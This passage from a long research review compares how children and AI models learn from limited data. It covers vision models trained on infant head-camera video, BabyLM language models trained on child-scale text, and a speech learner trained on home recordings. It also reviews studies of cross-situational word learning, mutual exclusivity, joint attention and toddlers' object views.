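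On motion, the model trained on BabyView nearly matched the best supervised system given the same two frames. But some supervised systems normally follow a point through a whole video, and one of them, CoTracker3, scored 58.0% with two frames and 74.5% with the full video.

The depth result is good, but the test had only 103 examples. The model got 97 right (94.2%), while a version with about six times as many parameters got 92. The model matched or beat several systems trained to judge depth, but those used a single image, while it used a view from each eye. The supervised system that also used both views made no mistakes.

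The Zero-shot World Model's advantage over DINOv3 disappears for outlines. DINOv3 trained on BabyView scored 0.52 with pictures twice as wide and high, slightly better than the Zero-shot World Model at its normal resolution. A standard objective can therefore get about as much from a child's video on this task.

The physics test used 100 pairs of frames showing a hand and one or two objects on a table. It checked, for example, whether the model predicted that a pushed object would set another one moving, or that an object would fall when its support was removed. The pass mark is low because a prediction can be closer to the outcome than to the first frame and still be inaccurate. A finer score measures how much of the change the model predicted, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. For the movement of the object the hand was handling, the larger version scored 0.93 in tests of whether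 an object moves as a whole, but 0.74 when that object was the lower of two in a stack.

V-JEPA2 scored 37% on physics after training on the child's video, while the public version, trained on far more video, scored 96%. The low score therefore reflects a failure to learn from this video rather than a general weakness of the method.

Aw and colleagues also trained the model on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. This version did about as well on most tasks as the model trained on all 34 children. In a stricter test, the network went through the child's video only once, in order of age, with clips shuffled only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Performance remained similar on all the tasks.

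Word learning suffered much more under comparable conditions. CVCL did little better than guessing after a single pass through its data in order. One likely reason is that it had far fewer useful examples. The single child's 132 hours of video contain about 14 million frames, and nearly every pair of neighbouring frames can be used to test a prediction. CVCL had 37,500 utterances, many of which didn't describe what was in view.

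Variety still helped the Zero-shot World Model. Training on 7,000 hours of varied video raised its motion score by about ten points and its other scores by less.

A comparison with brain recordings also suggests that the Zero-shot World Model loses little when trained on a child's video. The team measured how well each network's internal activity predicted the responses of higher visual areas in people and macaques. Training on BabyView instead of the usual data lowered V-JEPA2's best score by 10.4%, but the Zero-shot World Model's by only 2.1%.

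The model made 80% of its eventual improvement on depth after the equivalent of about four waking days of video, and on outlines after about 66 days. This order could reflect the difficulty of the tests, and the team has no matching measurements from children.

### The objective or the readout?

The good results could come from what the network learned or from how it was queried. The team separated the two by training another version with 90% of both frames hidden. They also tried a simpler readout that matches features. For example, it finds where a point has moved by picking the patch in the second frame with the most similar embedding.

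| Hidden in first and second frame | Readout | Motion | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 90% (standard) | Changing the picture | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.50 |
| 0% and 90% (standard) | Matching features | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.42 |
| 90% and 90% | Changing the picture | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.48 |
| 90% and 90% | Matching features | 34.4% | 69.5% | 0.38 |

Performance on depth depends mainly on the training objective, while performance on outlines depends mainly on the readout, the method used to extract the answer. With the readout that changes the picture, the standard objective adds 22 points on depth but only 0.02 on outlines. With the standard objective, the same readout adds 7 points on depth and 0.08 on outlines.

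Hiding 90% of both frames also shows the network far fewer patches, which might explain its lower scores. A third version hid 45% of each frame, so it received as many patches in total as the standard one. It did even worse on motion (48.2%) and outlines (0.21) and reached only 73.8% on depth. The standard version's advantage therefore comes from how the visible patches are divided between the frames.

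The simpler readout also allows a fairer comparison with DINOv3, which can't use the other one. When both models were trained on BabyView and read by matching features, the Zero-shot World Model scored higher on motion (52.6% to 34.9%) and depth (87.2% to 72.8%), but lower on outlines (0.42 to 0.48). DINOv3's coarser patches may account for some of the difference in motion, although the team zoomed in on the pictures to compensate. The new objective thus seems to get more information about motion and depth out of a child's video, but not about outlines.

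### Longer events and names

The model uses only two frames at a time, so it can't handle events that depend on longer memory. Aw and colleagues left out object permanence, the knowledge that a toy still exists when it is out of sight, because it requires remembering more than one earlier frame. The model also makes only one prediction, so when several outcomes are possible, such as a ball rolling either way, it tends to average them into a blur.

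Psychologists often study what infants know about physics by testing whether they look longer at an impossible event than at a possible one. *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, from November 2026, applies this idea to V-JEPA models, using prediction error as a measure of surprise. Early in its training on BabyView, one model had a larger error for the impossible video in 66 of 150 pairs, fewer than the 75 expected from guessing. Counting only the error at the place and time of the impossible event raised the number to 71. Further training brought modest improvements.

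Where researchers measure a model's error can change their conclusion. A model trained on SAYCam scored about 80% on whether objects move continuously when researchers averaged its error over the whole picture, but 54% when they measured it only at the violation. Much of its apparent knowledge of physics therefore came from differences elsewhere in the video. The Zero-shot World Model's 94% on physics is also a whole-picture score, but its finer scores for the handled object show that it predicts much of the right movement in the right place.

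The readouts are another reason to be cautious about comparing the model with a child. A child has no researcher to specify that moving one patch and collecting the pixels that move with it will outline a cup. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have supplied such procedures, but their experiments don't test this. They also used supervised systems as a stand-in for human performance instead of giving children the same tests.

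The Zero-shot World Model narrows the gap for perceiving motion, depth and simple contact between objects, but it doesn't learn what anything is called. It can outline a cup without linking it to the word "cup". Frank and colleagues' word-learning study used DINOv3 for its infant-trained encoders, so it doesn't show whether an encoder trained with the new objective would make words easier to learn. Researchers could test this with the same BabyView utterances by freezing the model's network and training only the link to words. Its weaker score when outlining objects by feature matching is a reason not to assume that it would do better than DINOv3.

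## How far does a child's share of words go, and does seeing help?

Language models have the opposite limitation to the Zero-shot World Model, since they can learn to use "cup" in a sentence without ever processing a picture of one. Researchers can train them on as many words as a child hears to find out how much of the data efficiency gap lies in language itself. They can then add pictures to test whether seeing makes up for a shortage of words.

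### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. The smaller limit falls within the 6 to 27 million words that the Princeton team transcribed around each child. At Frank's upper bound of a million words a month, a child would take more than eight years to hear 100 million.

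These limits apply to the size of the training text, which a model can process many times. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that the first two editions set no limit on repetition. The organisers argued that people can also return to their memories of language, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this assumption.

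The third BabyLM Challenge allowed models up to ten passes through the training data, or up to a billion words on the larger track. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that a child is unlikely to hear the same words repeated dozens or hundreds of times. More passes had also improved scores in 2024, which favored teams with more computing power. Even with the limit, a child hearing a million words a month would need about 83 years to hear as many words as a model can process.

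The text also differs from what children hear. Only about 29% of the organisers' 100-million-word corpus comes from CHILDES, an archive of children's conversations. The rest includes children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia, and entrants can use other text instead. By Bazin and colleagues' count, child-directed speech made up about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text, while the 2025 winner on the smaller track used none. BabyLM therefore tests how well models learn from the amount of language a child hears, more than from the kind.

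The table shows average scores on the 2025 edition's language tests. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. A better design and training method therefore made more difference than a tenfold increase in text, although the organisers had included GPT-2 as a deliberately simple baseline. The best new entry on the smaller track focused training on hidden words that the model predicted poorly. Many teams ordered the text from simple to complex to imitate childhood, but orders designed by people didn't consistently help.

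### Grammar comes first

The models do best at grammar. A standard test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences such as "The dogs sleep" and "The dogs sleeps", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%. In 2025, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on far more text. In May 2026, the best score on the 100-million-word track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

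Bazin and colleagues nevertheless find that models trained on realistic amounts of text generally score below humans on such tests. They also cite the criticism that these tests are too easy for models, since people can judge a sentence without seeing an ungrammatical version of it.

Knowledge of the world lags much further behind. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading models on the 10-million-word track in September 2026. They scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP but only 36% to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5%. The top-scoring model overall came from Yang's team, whose AI research system had planned and run the experiments. That model beat the best outside entry by only 0.45 points.

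In a study described by Charpentier and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words also fell well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual norms of conversation, for example by giving too little information. Another study found that children consistently produced the article "a" before "the", while models learned "the" earlier.

The models also couldn't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, far more than a child hears.

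### Language models of individual families

For *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues trained a separate language model on the home transcripts of each of 20 English-speaking BabyView families, instead of using a mixed corpus. The families' transcripts ranged from about 1,000 tokens to 725,000 and totaled 2.8 million, less than half of what the Princeton team transcribed in its quietest home.

The team also trained models on mixtures of families, limited to the size of the largest family's transcripts. The test questions used only words found in the BabyView transcripts. In the table, "Properties" tests whether a model infers that an invented kind of thing shares the properties of its category. Word similarity is the correlation with people's judgments of how alike two words are. The results are for one version of GPT-2, averaged over five training runs.

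| Training data | Tokens | Grammar | Properties | World knowledge | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, on average | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 0.05 |
| Largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 0.04 |
| Mixture of 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 0.04 |
| Everything from 20 families | 2,842,000 | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% | 0.15 |
| Guessing | – | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

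Grammar improved clearly with more speech, while world knowledge stayed at chance. Spreading the same number of tokens over more families didn't reliably help. Frank and colleagues found a similar result when they trained word-learning models on one child or many.

Performance rose more steeply when the team used dialogues that GPT-4 wrote for imaginary children. Feng and colleagues suggest that these dialogues may be richer and more varied than real family talk. But the synthetic datasets ranged from 10 million to 200 million tokens, so even the smallest was more than three times the size of the whole BabyView collection. The steeper rise could therefore reflect the amount of text as well as its content.

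Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. To find out why, the team measured 175 features of the transcripts, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and turn-taking, and looked for those that best predicted the models' scores. The most consistent predictor was how predictable each word was from the one before it. Others included the variety of grammatical patterns and how many words the child and the caregivers spoke.

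These predictors are tentative. The analysis had only 25 datasets, five of them combinations of the others, and many more features than that. Three statistical methods, four models and three tests gave 36 lists of the ten best predictors, and even the most consistent feature appeared in only nine of them. The number of words spoken also partly reflects the dataset's size. The differences between families were often no larger than those between training runs on the same data, so some of what the features seem to explain may be chance.

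Feng and colleagues also checked whether the same words were hard for the models and for children. For each word on a vocabulary checklist, they estimated the age at which half of the BabyView children said it, then tried to predict that age from the probability the models assigned to the word in context. These probabilities were related to the ages, but predicted them no better than a count of how often each word occurred.

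### Learning words from sound, one day at a time

All these models receive text already divided into words. Raviv and colleagues built a learner that has to find the words in a stream of sound. They trained a separate copy for each of eight children in the Princeton recordings, using the speech from that child's home in its original order. *Science* has since published the study, as a Russian news report noted in November (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*).

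The learner has three parts. An encoder learns its own set of 512 units and assigns one to each 20 milliseconds of sound. A decoder learns to predict the next unit from those before it. A dictionary stores the sequences of units that the decoder predicts reliably, and many of these are words.

The team tested the learner after every simulated week on speech from the following week. An occurrence of a word counted as correct if the learner's confidence stayed high or rose over at least 90% of the word's duration. A word counted as learned after 15 correct occurrences.

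On average, the eight learners acquired 37.5 of the 39 English speech sounds by about 12 to 15 months. Those with enough recordings later learned thousands of words. The learner for a child the team calls Coral had acquired nearly all of the 649 words on a vocabulary checklist by 24 months.

The learner acquired far fewer words when it heard much less speech. With 70% of Coral's daily speech, it acquired about 90% as many checklist words as with all of it. With 30%, it acquired only 80 by 24 months, and with 10% it acquired none. Less speech presumably also meant fewer training updates, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of hearing less speech from the effect of training less.

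Hearing everything once wasn't enough either, even though Coral's home supplied roughly 10 million tokens a year. The learner also needed its daily replay of earlier speech, for a total of about 25 to 30 rounds a day including the first hearing, which is well over BabyLM's limit of ten passes. With 8 hours of speech a day and 25 rounds, the replay comes to

$$(25 - 1) \times 8 = 192 \text{ hours a night}$$

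If this happened during 12 hours of sleep, the brain would have to replay speech at 16 times its normal speed.

### Matching the learner to the child

To compare the learner with each child, the team used checklists that parents filled in monthly. From 8 to 16 months, parents marked which words their child understood. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to the running total:

$$N(t) = \frac{649}{1 + e^{-S(t - T)}}$$

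Here *T* is the age at which the child knows half the words and *S* sets how steeply the curve rises. After 16 months, parents reported only the words their child said, so later comprehension figures are estimates from the curve. Parents reported that Coral understood 97 words at 12 months, but the figure of 632 words at 24 months is an extrapolation.

The children reached the halfway point between 12 and 22 months of age, and the learners reached it at close to the same ages. Averaged over the whole curve, each learner's timing differed from its child's by about 22 days.

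Much of this agreement comes from how the team set up the learners. They chose each learner's number of updates per hour of speech, *U*, from the age at which the child understood 50 words:

$$U \approx \frac{100{,}000}{H \times X}$$

*H* is the number of hours of speech up to that age, and *X* is the number of rounds a day. Suppose one child understands 50 words after 1,000 hours of speech and another after 2,000. With 25 rounds a day, the first child's learner makes four updates per hour and the second's makes two, so the child who needs more speech gets a learner that updates less often.

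The team also used the age at which the child knew half the words to set the timing of the decoder's learning, and chose the number of rounds that best matched the child's curve. A close match at the halfway point is therefore weak evidence that the model explains why one child learns words earlier than another. The team adjusted the steepness of the curve less directly, and it matched only partly.

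The learners also followed an artificial schedule, each receiving 2 hours of speech a day at first and 8 by 14 months, while the recordings from the children's homes averaged only 3 to 7.5 hours a day. Using the same schedule for every learner removes some of the difference in how much speech each child heard. Three of the children's recordings ran out after 14 to 20 simulated months, so the team extrapolated those learners' curves.

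The team also simplified the sound by turning the transcripts back into speech with a text-to-speech program, using eight women's voices, one modelled on the child's mother. This removed background noise, overlapping talk and natural intonation, but kept any errors in the original transcription.

Most importantly, the learners had no pictures and didn't connect words to anything outside speech. A person can learn to predict every syllable of a song in a foreign language without knowing what it is about. "Cup" counts as learned in roughly this sense, while the checklist counts words that parents believe their child understands. The study makes a good case that home speech is regular enough for a learner to find its sounds and words, but it doesn't address how a child learns what the words mean.

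### Do pictures help?

In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2024), Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas trained language models with and without pictures on datasets of different sizes. Pictures made word learning more efficient when there was little text, but the advantage mostly disappeared with more. This may be because enough text supplies much of the same information. A model that has processed "cup" thousands of times alongside "drink", "wash" and "spill" has less to gain from a picture of a cup. Children hear few enough words that seeing might still help them.

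BabyLM's image-text track has produced less encouraging results. The competition introduced a corpus of words and pictures in its 2024 edition, which *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes. Half of the corpus's 100 million words are descriptions of 2.9 million images, and the rest is ordinary text. No entry beat the organisers' own two models in 2024. In 2025 the only entry did worse than both:

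| Model | Pictures | Language tests | Picture tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 55.4 | – |
| GPT-BERT, best version | No | 63.0 | – |
| Flamingo (organisers) | Yes | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| GIT (organisers) | Yes | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| BitMar (2025 entry) | Yes | 49.0 | 26.7 |

The organisers' models with pictures did about as well on language as GPT-2, after processing the same total of about a billion words. But this isn't a controlled test of pictures. The organisers halved the amount of every other kind of text, including children's conversations, to make room for the image descriptions, and repeated the descriptions 16 times but the ordinary text only four. The models also differ in design, which led to a gap of nearly eight points between the two that had no pictures.

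The track's organisers supplied ready-made image embeddings, which may also have limited models' performance. A workshop paper made this argument, and Charpentier and colleagues accept it. The paper's models beat the organisers' models by controlling, word by word, how much they relied on the picture. In 2026, BabyLM dropped the separate track and allowed image-text data in its main tracks.

More direct comparisons also show little benefit from images. One study in the 2025 workshop found that training with images lowered scores on text-only grammar tests. Averaging the model's weights with those of a text-only model recovered part of the loss. Learning to match words with images also mostly lowered the scores of Lin and colleagues' text encoder, as described earlier.

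These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the tests measure grammar. A photograph of sleeping dogs is little help in choosing between "the dogs sleep" and "the dogs sleeps". Zhuang and colleagues tested word meanings, where a picture is more useful. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues' language score included word meanings, and their corpora were small enough that pictures should have helped.

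If seeing helps a model learn words, it probably helps most with concrete ones such as "cup" and "dog", whose meanings a picture can show. It should help less with "think" or "because", and an average over all words could hide the difference. Researchers could test this by training the same model on the same sentences with matching pictures, shuffled pictures and no pictures. They would also need to vary the amount of text and score concrete and abstract words separately.

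## Which learning signals do children have that image-text training lacks?

A captioned photograph contains only part of what a child can use to learn the word "cup". She can pick the cup up, see where her father is looking when he names it, and hear the word again the next day in another room. *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constructivist framework in which children build their knowledge of language from experience. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, the team's central claim is that children learn faster than AI because of how they learn, not how much information they receive. Children get coordinated signals from several senses. As their social and motor skills grow, they also create new chances to learn, for example by crawling towards a toy or pointing at it.

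Rowland and colleagues offer the framework as a basis for future theories and do not quantify these advantages. To show that a signal makes learning more efficient, researchers have to train a model with it and find that the model learns more from the same amount of data. They have done this for only some of the proposed signals.

### Tracking words across scenes

Suppose a child knows neither "ball" nor "cup". In one scene she hears both words and sees a ball and a cup. In another she hears only "ball" and sees a ball and a dog. In a third she hears only "cup" and sees a cup and a dog. No single scene settles what either word means, but counting across all three does:

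| Word | Heard with a ball in view | With a cup in view | With a dog in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ball" | 2 times | 1 time | 1 time |
| "cup" | 1 time | 2 times | 1 time |

Psychologists use the term cross-situational learning for working out what a word means by comparing the different situations in which it is heard. Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, tested whether adults can learn many words at once this way. They taught 38 students 18 invented words for uncommon objects, such as a rasp. Each trial showed several objects and played their names, with no sign of which name belonged to which object. Every word came up six times, and training took less than six minutes per condition. The students then heard one word at a time and chose among four pictures, so guessing would have given an average of 4.5 correct answers out of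 18.

| Words and objects per trial | Possible pairings per trial | Trials | Words learned, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 54 | over 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 36 | over 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 27 | almost 10 |

Many of the students had insisted before the test that they knew none of the words.

In a second experiment, every trial had four words and four objects. Students who had to learn nine words got about five right, even after twelve repetitions of each. With 18 words and only six repetitions, they got 9.5 right. A larger vocabulary pairs each word with a wider mix of wrong objects, so false links are weaker. A child at home lacks this advantage because the same table and chairs are in view whatever anyone says. The result is also in tension with Clerkin and colleagues' proposal that seeing only a few objects makes names easier to learn, though a child who can recognise only a few things may ignore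 the rest of the room.

Infants can also learn words by tracking which objects appear with them across different situations. In *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, Smith and Yu (2008) showed 55 infants aged 12 or 14 months 30 slides, each with two coloured shapes and two spoken, invented words. After less than four minutes, the infants looked longer at the right shape when they heard its name. The effect was reliable for four of the six words in each age group, and 46 of the 55 infants showed it when their results were averaged across words.

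Learning words was far easier in these experiments than it is at home, because each word's object was in view whenever the word was played. In BabyView homes, only about one utterance in eight closely matches the scene. Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023) note in *What have we learned from 15 years of research* that most studies use few words and test people immediately after training. They also cite doubts about whether young children's learning in these tasks is robust or lasting.

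### Many possibilities or one guess?

A learner could pass Yu and Smith's test without counting how often words and objects appear together. *Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013) argues that people guess one meaning for a word and remember only that guess. They keep the guess if it fits the next scene in which they hear the word, and otherwise drop it and guess again.

The two accounts make different predictions for the ball example. After the first two scenes, a learner who counts has seen a ball with "ball" twice and anything else only once, so she has the right answer. A learner who makes single guesses has a 50% chance of choosing the ball in the first scene and keeping it in the second. If she chose the cup, she has to guess afresh between the ball and the dog, because she doesn't remember that the ball was also there before. Her chance of being right is

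$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{3}{4}$$

An earlier experiment by members of the same team provides some evidence for single guesses. Adults watched silent clips of parents talking to toddlers and guessed which word the parent had said at the moment marked by a nonsense word. Those who guessed wrongly on one clip were right 11% of the time on the next clip for the same word, compared with 9% for adults who had seen no earlier clip. The first group had therefore learned almost nothing from the earlier clip, even when most other viewers had guessed correctly from it. Trueswell and colleagues then found the same pattern with simpler pictures, in both people's choices and their eye movements.

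Later experiments found evidence that learners also remember some of the other possible meanings. In one that Roembke and colleagues describe, adults were retrained on words they had apparently failed to learn, mixed with new ones. They learned the old words better than the new ones, so they must have kept partial knowledge of them. In another, people who clicked on the right object also glanced at wrong objects that had often accompanied the word. Roembke and colleagues favour a mixed account, in which associations build up gradually while explicit guesses direct attention. Some studies suggest that younger children keep only one guess per word.

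Image-text training has this signal too. A contrastive model slightly adjusts its links between words and images with every pair, which makes it a cross-situational learner, and Frank and colleagues use it as one. Older models of the process received lists, such as the words "look", "a" and "ball" with the symbols BALL and SHOE. *Learning word-referent mappings and concepts from raw inputs* (2020) replaced the symbols with ambiguous scenes made of pixels, and CVCL did the same with Sam's recordings from a real home. If toddlers really keep only one guess per word, they use less of the evidence in each scene than these models do, so their efficiency would have to come from something else, such as better guesses.

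### One name per object

A learner can make better guesses about what words mean by assuming that an object has only one name. Suppose a child knows "cup", sees a cup and a whisk, and hears "whisk" for the first time. Under this assumption, the new word must refer to the whisk. *Reinforcement and inference in cross-situational word learning* contrasts this kind of inference with a learner that only counts how often words and objects appear together. After this one scene, that learner would find the cup and the whisk equally likely to be the meaning of "whisk".

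Children tend to assume that each object has only one name, an assumption that Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel termed mutual exclusivity in 1988. *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling* (2024) describes a typical test, in which a child who knows bananas but not mangoes sees one of each and is asked for the "dax". She tends to choose the mango. If she already knows names for all the objects in view, she may take a new word such as "paw" to mean part of one of them.

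*Prior Exposure and Toddlers’ Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* describes children as quick and accurate at picking out what a new word refers to, but less accurate when researchers later test their memory for it. A child who hears an object named once can therefore know which object to learn about without remembering the word.

Researchers can build the assumption into a model's loss. CLIP's loss scores each picture against the wrong words, which discourages the model from giving a picture several names, and each word against the wrong pictures, which discourages it from using a word for several kinds of thing. But this penalty applies only to words that did not accompany the picture, so it could not prevent CVCL from confusing "hand" with "sand".

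In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (2024), a model trained on pictures and spoken words tended to match a new word to a new object, as children do. Every version of the model showed this bias, and it was strongest in those that started with more prior knowledge, especially of vision. So the bias may result from knowing some things well, rather than being a rule that a learner needs in advance. A strong form of the bias also can't be essential, since the paper cites evidence that it is weaker in children learning two or three languages, for whom a cup has more than one name.

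Large vision-language models showed less of it in May 2025. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, placed everyday objects and 64 computer-designed shapes in virtual living rooms and bedrooms, then asked seven models where the "dax" was. Their score is

$$\text{ME} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{known}}}{p_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{known}}}$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is how often the model places the new word on the new object and $p_{\text{known}}$ how often it places it on a familiar one. Both count only scenes in which the model recognised the familiar objects. A model that chose the new object 30% of the time, a familiar one 20% of the time and otherwise marked the background or gave no answer would score 0.2.

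The models' bias was weak, and it dropped sharply when scenes became slightly more complex. When a scene had two new objects, a description of where things were helped some models choose between them. Most of the seven models were built to find objects from ordinary descriptions, and the best-known, Gemini 2.0, is several generations old, so current models may do better.

None of these experiments measured whether the bias reduces the amount of data needed. A fair test would train two models on the same child's recordings, one of them with a penalty for giving two names to one kind of thing, and compare how many words each learned. Vong and colleagues suggested something similar for "hand".

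### What another person is attending to

A parent who looks at a whisk, points to it and names it removes most of the ambiguity about what the word means before the child starts counting which objects it occurs with. Psychologists use the term joint attention for a child and an adult attending to the same thing, with both aware that they are doing so. Either person can initiate it. The child may follow her father's gaze to the whisk, or he may notice her reaching for it and name it.

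Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek (2024), in *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond*, describe decades of research that identifies such interactions as a foundation for language. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (2026) cites studies in which infants who followed gaze and pointed more later gained vocabulary faster, and others that link vocabulary to how often caregivers talk about what a child is already attending to. These findings are mostly correlational. A child who points a lot may also be ahead in other ways and get more replies from her parents.

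Eye-tracking shows in more detail how attention and naming are related. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes how the psychologist Chen Yu, who worked on the 2007 experiment, now records families in a laboratory built like an apartment. Parents and toddlers wear eye trackers, and nearly 30 cameras film the rooms. In a recent study of picture-book reading, toddlers' own pointing did more than their parents' pointing to organise attention and reduce uncertainty about what a word meant. Toddlers learned a word more efficiently when they were the ones who directed attention to the picture. They may have pointed to pictures that already interested them, so the pointing may not be the only cause.

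An adult's pointing can fail simply because the child can't see the target. When Yu recorded his own children's view, he found that this happened often.

The University of Cambridge's *Eye contact helps infants tune in to speakers brainwaves and learn language* describes a July 2026 experiment that varied one social cue, eye contact. In the experiment, 42 infants aged eight to ten months in Britain and Singapore watched videos of a woman speaking three invented languages, wearing clear glasses for one, partly shaded glasses for another and dark glasses for the third. The infants watched the screen for about the same time in each case, but they learned only the language she spoke in clear glasses. Their brain activity also followed the speaker's more closely when they could see her eyes, and this synchrony predicted learning better than the infants' own brain activity did.

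Each language consisted of repeated groups of three syllables, so the infants learned sound patterns rather than meanings. The speaker was recorded and couldn't respond to them, so the effect came from visible eyes rather than well-timed replies. Replies may also matter. Dolan (2026), in *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains*, describes a 2003 study in which nine-month-olds learned foreign speech sounds from a live person but not from a video of the same lessons.

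The evidence on eye contact is mixed. *Ten-month-old infants' neural tracking of naturalistic speech* reports that a speaker's gaze did not make infants' brains track ordinary speech more closely. A systematic review, *Do the Eyes Have It?*, found only three studies of how gaze affects infants' neural processing of speech, and in one of them gaze helped only when the adult also used the sing-song style people use with babies. The 2026 result needs repeating, ideally with words that refer to something.

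### Would a model learn more if it knew what people meant?

Michael Frank, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum built speakers' intentions into a model in *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning* (2009). Their model jointly inferred what each word means and which of the objects present the speaker meant to talk about, so it could treat some words as referring to nothing in view. On transcripts of mothers playing with infants, its word-object pairings were more precise than those of models that relied on co-occurrence alone. It also tended to match new words to new objects without a separate rule for doing so. But people had listed the objects for each utterance, so the model didn't have to find them in a picture or interpret anyone's gaze.

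A newer result gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge could be worth to a model that does start from pictures. As described earlier, training only on utterances that referred to something visible raised the score of Frank and colleagues' best model from 81.6% to 88.8%. That is equivalent to removing about 39% of its errors:

$$\frac{88.8 - 81.6}{100 - 81.6} \approx 0.39$$

A child would have to use gaze, gesture and tone of voice to pick out those utterances, and nobody has shown that these cues work as well as the AI filter did. But the filter only removed whole utterances. Gaze could also show which object in a crowded frame a word refers to, so 39% isn't an upper limit.

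The remaining speech is still useful. The model's similarities between nouns matched people's judgments better when it trained on everything than on the selected pairs alone. Talk about absent things may help connect "spoon" to "soup", even if it does little to connect "spoon" to a spoon. Some useful utterances also contain no name. About 10% of pairs referred to something in view, but only 7% named it, and most of the others used phrases like "look at that!" A model that matches words with pictures learns little from such a phrase, but a child may turn to look at the object before hearing the next sentence.

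Frank and colleagues suggest building models that learn for themselves which utterances are informative. They cite evidence that word learning is faster in toddlers who are more sensitive to social cues and in children who hear more speech about what is in view.

### Bringing things close

A toddler who wants to look at a cup usually picks it up. Moving it from 120 centimetres away to 30 makes it look four times as wide, so a cup that filled 1% of her view now fills about 16% and hides some of the clutter behind it. When she turns it over, she also sees its top, underside and inside.

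In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018), Sven Bambach and colleagues, including Smith and Yu, tested whether these views are better for learning. They recorded toddlers and parents playing together with the same toys, then trained object-recognition networks on each one's view. Networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys significantly better than those trained on the parents' views. The toddlers' views included many large, clear images of each toy and a wider range of unusual ones. The recordings were made in the same room at the same time, so the advantage came from how the toddlers moved and what they did with the toys.

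*Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* found a similar advantage without labels, in models trained on the area around a toddler's gaze.

These studies come from laboratory play with a small set of toys, and recognising a particular toy is easier than recognising any member of its category. Oppenheimer reports Yu's example of what makes children impressive, a child who plays with a toy police car and then recognises a real one in the street. Large, varied views of the toy might help with that, but the experiments don't test it, and they don't involve words. A useful next experiment would be to crop the frames in a word-learning model's training data around the child's gaze whenever someone names an object, and compare how many words the model learns with and without the cropping.

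### Knowing that two views belong together

Image-text pairs from the web don't show what came before or after each photograph. Contrastive training on images alone usually treats any two photographs as different things, so if a dataset contains two views of a chair taken a step apart, the loss separates their embeddings. A child has good reason to link the two views, because one follows the other and she can sense that she has barely moved.

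Continuity in time helped Orhan, Gupta and Lake's network do better than a method that ignored frame order. The Zero-shot World Model also depends on this continuity.

Zhu and colleagues tested continuity in space. In their virtual house, they treated two pictures as a match if the simulated viewer had taken them from nearly the same position and direction (within 0.8 metres and 12 degrees for the largest set of pictures). The model needed no labels, only a record of where the viewer had been, which a child might get from her sense of balance and from how the scene shifts as she moves. The table shows how accurately classifiers built on the trained networks sorted ImageNet photographs.

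| Training pictures | Standard contrastive method | With position as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| House, about 100,000 | 17.4% | 18.1% |
| House, about 14,000 | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| House, about 14,000, with longer training | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Apartment, about 14,000 | 5.5% | 8.5% |

Position helped in every row, and it helped most when there were few pictures and little training. With longer training on the same 14,000 pictures of the house, the gain fell from about two points to one, so part of the benefit is faster learning rather than better final performance.

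The gain of 0.7 points on the largest set is less certain. The standard method's score had a standard error of about 0.4 points over three runs, and the researchers chose the distance and angle limits that gave the best results on the same test. When they doubled both limits, or ignored either position or direction, the model did worse than the standard method. A rule that is too loose treats a chair and the wall beside it as the same thing.

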